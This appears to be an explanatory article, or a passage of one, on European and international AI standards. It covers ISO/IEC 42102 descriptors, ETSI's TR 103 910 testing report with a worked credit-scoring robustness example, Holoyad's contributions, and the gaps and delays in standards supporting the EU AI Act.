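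A general-purpose language model is much harder to describe usefully. Its method is machine learning, typically self-supervised training on text followed by supervised and reinforcement learning. Its capabilities would include factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge, communication with feedback, and most of the list under emergent behaviour. A competitor's model would get almost the same entry. So would a much weaker model from a few years earlier, unless the descriptors also record how well a system performs. Nothing in the table of contents suggests that they do. Although accurate, these descriptions wouldn't help a buyer choose between the models.

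Describing the product instead of the model would help. A company might use the same language model in a customer service assistant and in an agent that writes and runs software. The assistant mainly communicates, while the agent also plans and acts, so their descriptions would differ.

The draft's annexes appear to take this route. One part of Annex B classifies advanced AI systems by use case, and another covers advanced machine learning models. It also has step-by-step instructions for describing a system and a table of computer vision tasks. Annex C covers the built-in assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns over others, which could help distinguish systems that would otherwise all count as "machine learning". All four annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but set no requirements.

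SC 42 had also seen that language needed more detailed treatment, and in Versailles it agreed to register preliminary work on a taxonomy of methods for natural language processing. The work's purposes included a possible extension to ISO/IEC 42102 and a clearer distinction between tasks and methods. A more detailed list of methods would help to distinguish older translation or search software from a modern language model, but would be less useful for comparing large models, which differ mainly in training data, scale and performance.

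### Legal standing

Supporters of the European project hoped it would help with the AI Act. In the proposal on BSI's website, they argued that the document could meet part of the Commission's standardisation request on transparency, for example by helping manufacturers explain a system's capabilities and limitations in the instructions for use. They added that there was practically no other standard for specifying what an AI system can do. They also suggested linking particular tests to pairs of methods and capabilities, and using the same pairs to specify the expertise assessors need.

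The evidence suggests that ISO/IEC 42102 will support the law in this way without giving a presumption of conformity. Its scope covers descriptors and a common understanding, with no requirements that a product could pass or fail. European standards written to support a law normally have an extra annex, usually called ZA, that matches their clauses to the legal requirements they cover. The European draft has Annexes A to D but no such annex. CEN and CENELEC could still add one, and the Commission would then have to list the standard for the presumption to apply, but a draft meant for that purpose would normally have the annex by the time of the public enquiry.

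Even if listed, the standard could cover only a small part of the transparency duty. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it. A manufacturer could use ISO/IEC 42102 to say that a product recognises objects by supervised learning, but would still need tests to show how often the product makes mistakes.

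## AI testing and the standards for the EU AI Act

Describing an AI system means recording which techniques it uses and what it can do, while testing it means measuring how well it works. In a conformity assessment, an assessor, often the manufacturer itself, compares the test results and much other evidence with the law's requirements and decides whether the product may go on sale.

Credit-scoring software, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, shows how testing differs from conformity assessment. An engineer can describe the software briefly as supervised learning that sorts loan applicants into classes, and test it by counting how often it misjudges who repaid in a set of old applications. For the conformity assessment, the provider must also show that it has managed the risks, checked its training data, built in logging and made human oversight possible. Software with a low error rate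 can still fail the assessment because its documentation is incomplete.

ISO/IEC 42102 deals with description. Holoyad's work on testing and conformity has mostly gone through ETSI.

### ETSI's testing committee

ETSI's committee on Methods for Testing and Specification, TC MTS, develops testing methods for others to use. According to ETSI's *TC MTS*, the committee's main products include TTCN-3, a language for writing and running tests, and TDL, a notation for designing them. These suit telecommunications well because a phone either follows a network protocol or doesn't. A tester can therefore write down the right response in advance, which is seldom possible with machine learning.

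The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS chairs the committee's separate AI working group. The group has produced three main documents: a report on testing machine-learning systems, ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), and a specification for continuous auditing (TS 104 008). Under continuous auditing, automated checks collect evidence for as long as a system is in use. This makes sense for AI because a company may retrain its model between audits. Continuous auditing could supply evidence for the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale, but it doesn't replace the assessment that the Act requires before sale. According to ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group*, the group also plans to assess general-purpose AI and use AI to write tests.

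The biography of Holoyad that ETSI published for the February 2026 conference lists him as vice chair of the parent committee, which confirms the undated author notes on the bookshop's page. His starting date is unknown. In *TC MTS Status Update*, Makedonski (2023) told ETSI's board in June 2023 that the vice chair, Dirk Tepelmann, was leaving, but named no successor. Holoyad may have succeeded Tepelmann then or later.

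According to the same biography, Holoyad contributes to risk-based testing of how robust AI systems are, and he programs simulated attacks on industrial Wi-Fi. By the time of that biography, he had also completed his second master's degree, in sustainable urban transformation.

### A robustness test, step by step

The working group's testing report, ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025), covers suitability for the task ("model relevance"), correctness, robustness, unwanted bias, information security, protection against exploitation, and explainability. Robustness means that a system keeps working under adverse conditions, such as missing data, a change in the population or a deliberate attack. The credit-scoring software, with invented numbers, can illustrate how a team would test for robustness.

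The team first makes the criterion measurable. ETSI suggests repeating the correctness test under bad conditions and checking that the results stay within a tolerance. Suppose the bank knows that some applications lack income records, and decides in advance that this may raise the error rate by at most five percentage points. The software makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 complete applications (5%) and 200 on 1,000 applications without income records (20%). The error rate rises by 15 points, so the software fails the test.

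Together, the two batches contain 250 mistakes in 2,000 cases, or 12.5%. The bank would see that rate in practice only if half of its applicants had missing records. ETSI therefore weights every test case $i$ by $p_i$, the probability that it occurs in real use:

$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{failed}}p_i}{\sum_{i\in\text{all}}p_i}$$

If one application in ten lacks income records, the rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. That is a better forecast of the bank's overall error rate, but it hides the 20% error rate for people with incomplete records. The separate tolerance shows this problem, as does risk-based testing, in which testers concentrate on the failures that would do the most harm. ETSI accepts that a company may release software with known errors if they don't affect critical functions.

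The team could now retrain the model on incomplete applications or fill the gaps with estimates. Either way, it should repeat the other tests, because improving one property can worsen another. It could instead leave the model unchanged and have the surrounding software pass incomplete applications to a member of staff. The model would be no more robust, but the whole system might be acceptable. This is why ETSI wants testers to examine a model together with the software around it.

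Once the parts work together, acceptance testing compares the complete system with what its users need and with the applicable rules. Managers check the results against the exit criteria they agreed on during planning, then decide whether to release the system. Testing continues after release because a recession, for example, could change who applies for loans and make the old results unreliable.

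ETSI leaves difficult decisions to the company, including how large a tolerance may be. It concedes that nobody yet knows how to show that the testing of a neural network is complete. One proposed measure counts how many of the network's neurons the tests have activated, but the report cites research that found little correlation between this count and robustness.

Testers also often lack a correct answer to compare the output with. In metamorphic testing, they instead change the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, changing an applicant's name should not change the credit score. But someone has to choose the right change, and ETSI's own example is a poor one. ETSI proposes that flipping the image of a handwritten digit should not affect the result, although a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

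The report also has little on generative AI. Most of its measures are for classification, numerical prediction, grouping similar data, and learning from rewards. They are harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, which can be good or bad in many ways.

TR 103 910 contains only recommendations, so a bank could use the results of such a test as evidence in its conformity assessment but would gain no presumption of conformity from them.

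### Holoyad's part in the report

Fraunhofer FOKUS says in *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* that it developed the report with the University of Göttingen and the Federal Network Agency, but it names no individuals. The report has no list of authors, and its foreword and references mention neither Holoyad nor the agency. The only person with a documented role is Jürgen Großmann of Fraunhofer FOKUS, whom Makedonski listed as rapporteur, the person in charge of the draft.

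The classification scheme appears in the report. The chapter on model relevance repeatedly cites the 2023 book that Holoyad wrote with Hildesheim and Schmid, though the reference gives only the publisher. The chapter recommends breaking a task down into pairs of methods and capabilities. The capabilities are operations on data (identifying, classifying, selecting, comparing and generating), so the list is narrower than the one in the 2021 grid. A questionnaire on explainability also covers something like criticality, with questions about possible damage to data, finances, behaviour and well-being.

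Holoyad probably contributed to these passages, since he co-wrote the book and works on AI standards at the agency. They are also among the hardest parts to turn into a test. ETSI calls model relevance subjective and dependent on context. It lists eight advantages of the pairs, including easier comparison between models, but gives no worked example of a test that uses them. The credit-scoring team could run its robustness test without the pairs, although it would know to examine the training data if it knew the method.

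### Three presentations in 2023

Holoyad spoke at three meetings of the committee in 2023. His own proposals are in the January slides. The June and September slides mostly summarise material from the Commission and JTC 21, the European AI committee.

In his January Bundesnetzagentur slides, Holoyad surveys the standards bodies and then suggests two "potential work items". One is testing AI in communications networks. His examples, taken from a paper by Wojciech Samek and others for an ITU focus group, include reinforcement learning for controlling transmission power and supervised learning for predicting traffic. The column for the criteria to be tested is blank, presumably for the committee to fill in.

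The other suggestion, which cites the 2023 book, is a grid for testing trustworthiness at five levels: the AI model, the data, embedded components such as user interfaces, system integration, and the entire system. At each level, testers would consider nine criteria, including security, fairness, precision, explainability and human control. For the credit-scoring software, a fairness test of the data might look for groups with too few past loans, while a test of the entire system might check whether staff overrule the software more often for some groups than for others.

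TR 103 910 has similar levels, and adds tests of the training process and of the system in operation. The similarity doesn't show that the committee adopted Holoyad's grid. Separate tests for components, integration and the whole system are standard practice in software engineering, and by June 2023 Makedonski was already describing the report as close to a stable draft.

In June, Holoyad reported on the AI Act negotiations and the Commission's standardisation request. He credited nearly all of the material to Tatjana Evas of the Commission and to papers from a JTC 21 meeting in May. His slides covered the removal of Annex I, the list of AI techniques he had tied his classification to in 2022, and gave 30 April 2025 as the deadline for the standards.

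The June slides also help explain why Europe could not simply adopt international standards. JTC 21 had joined the work on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, too late to align it with the Act's article on quality management. The committee therefore planned "homegrown" standards wherever the international ones did not fit the law. According to the slides, Parliament also wanted the Commission to be able to write its own "common specifications" if standards were late or inadequate. The final Act gives the Commission such a power.

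In September, at a meeting in Mainz, Holoyad matched existing standards and drafts to the request's ten topics and listed what was missing. He credited the lists to JTC 21's work programme, so the gaps are the committee's findings and not his own analysis. They included:

- Accuracy: standards for image analysis and minimum thresholds, as well as for classification, numerical prediction, recommendations and clustering.
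- Robustness: taxonomies for language and vision systems, guidance on thresholds, and methods for AI other than neural networks.
- Conformity assessment: testing methods, treatment of bias, and the skills that auditors need.

One unfinished draft, on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, was listed under four of the ten topics: logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It was the only entry for human oversight. Any delay to that draft would have held up several parts of the request.

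### What became of the request and the gaps

JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025, its draft on quality management became the first of its drafts for the AI Act to reach public enquiry. In February 2026, the programme published by ETSI still listed a talk by the committee's chair on harmonised standards "on the finishing stretch".

Work outside JTC 21 has narrowed some of the gaps. ISO's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and uses risk to select the tests. It is linked to the earlier ISO document suggested for adoption in the September slides. The table compares five of the gaps with the 2025 specification and with TR 103 910, neither of which is a harmonised standard.

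| Gap in September 2023 | Later work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of AI systems | ISO's specification has requirements and guidance | No presumption of conformity |
| Robustness taxonomies for language and vision | TR 103 910 lists general kinds of robustness | No separate taxonomy for either |
| Robustness thresholds | TR 103 910 suggests a tolerance range | How to set the range |
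| Robustness of non-neural AI | TR 103 910 covers other machine learning | Symbolic AI |
| Accuracy measures | TR 103 910 has measures for classification, numerical prediction and clustering | Recommendation systems |

The missing thresholds matter most for enforcement. Two banks could run the same robustness test, choose different tolerances and both claim to pass, and an inspector would have no agreed figure to check their results against.

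The delay also affected the law's timetable. Holoyad's slides from September 2023 listed the AI Act's expected start as late 2025 to early 2026. The adopted Act set August 2026 for most high-risk uses on its list, including credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking these dates to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council had to agree to the change, so the dates that apply to a company are those in the current text of the Act.

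ETSI's TC MTS held its 98th meeting at Fraunhofer FOKUS in June 2026. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS, the AI group is developing documentation schemes, auditing procedures and test methods that companies can use to meet the Act's requirements.

### The 2026 talk on AI agents

On 10 February 2026 Holoyad gave a 15-minute talk called "Driving Agentic AI: methods, capabilities and the autonomy of means" at the ETSI AI and Data Conference in Sophia Antipolis, France. Agentic AI refers to systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, for instance by using other software. The talk was part of a session on how regulation and standards could support the technology, which also had speakers from ETSI, Telefónica and Airbus. Methods and capabilities are the two main terms of Holoyad's classification. The programme published by ETSI contains no summary of the talk and no explanation of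 "autonomy of means".
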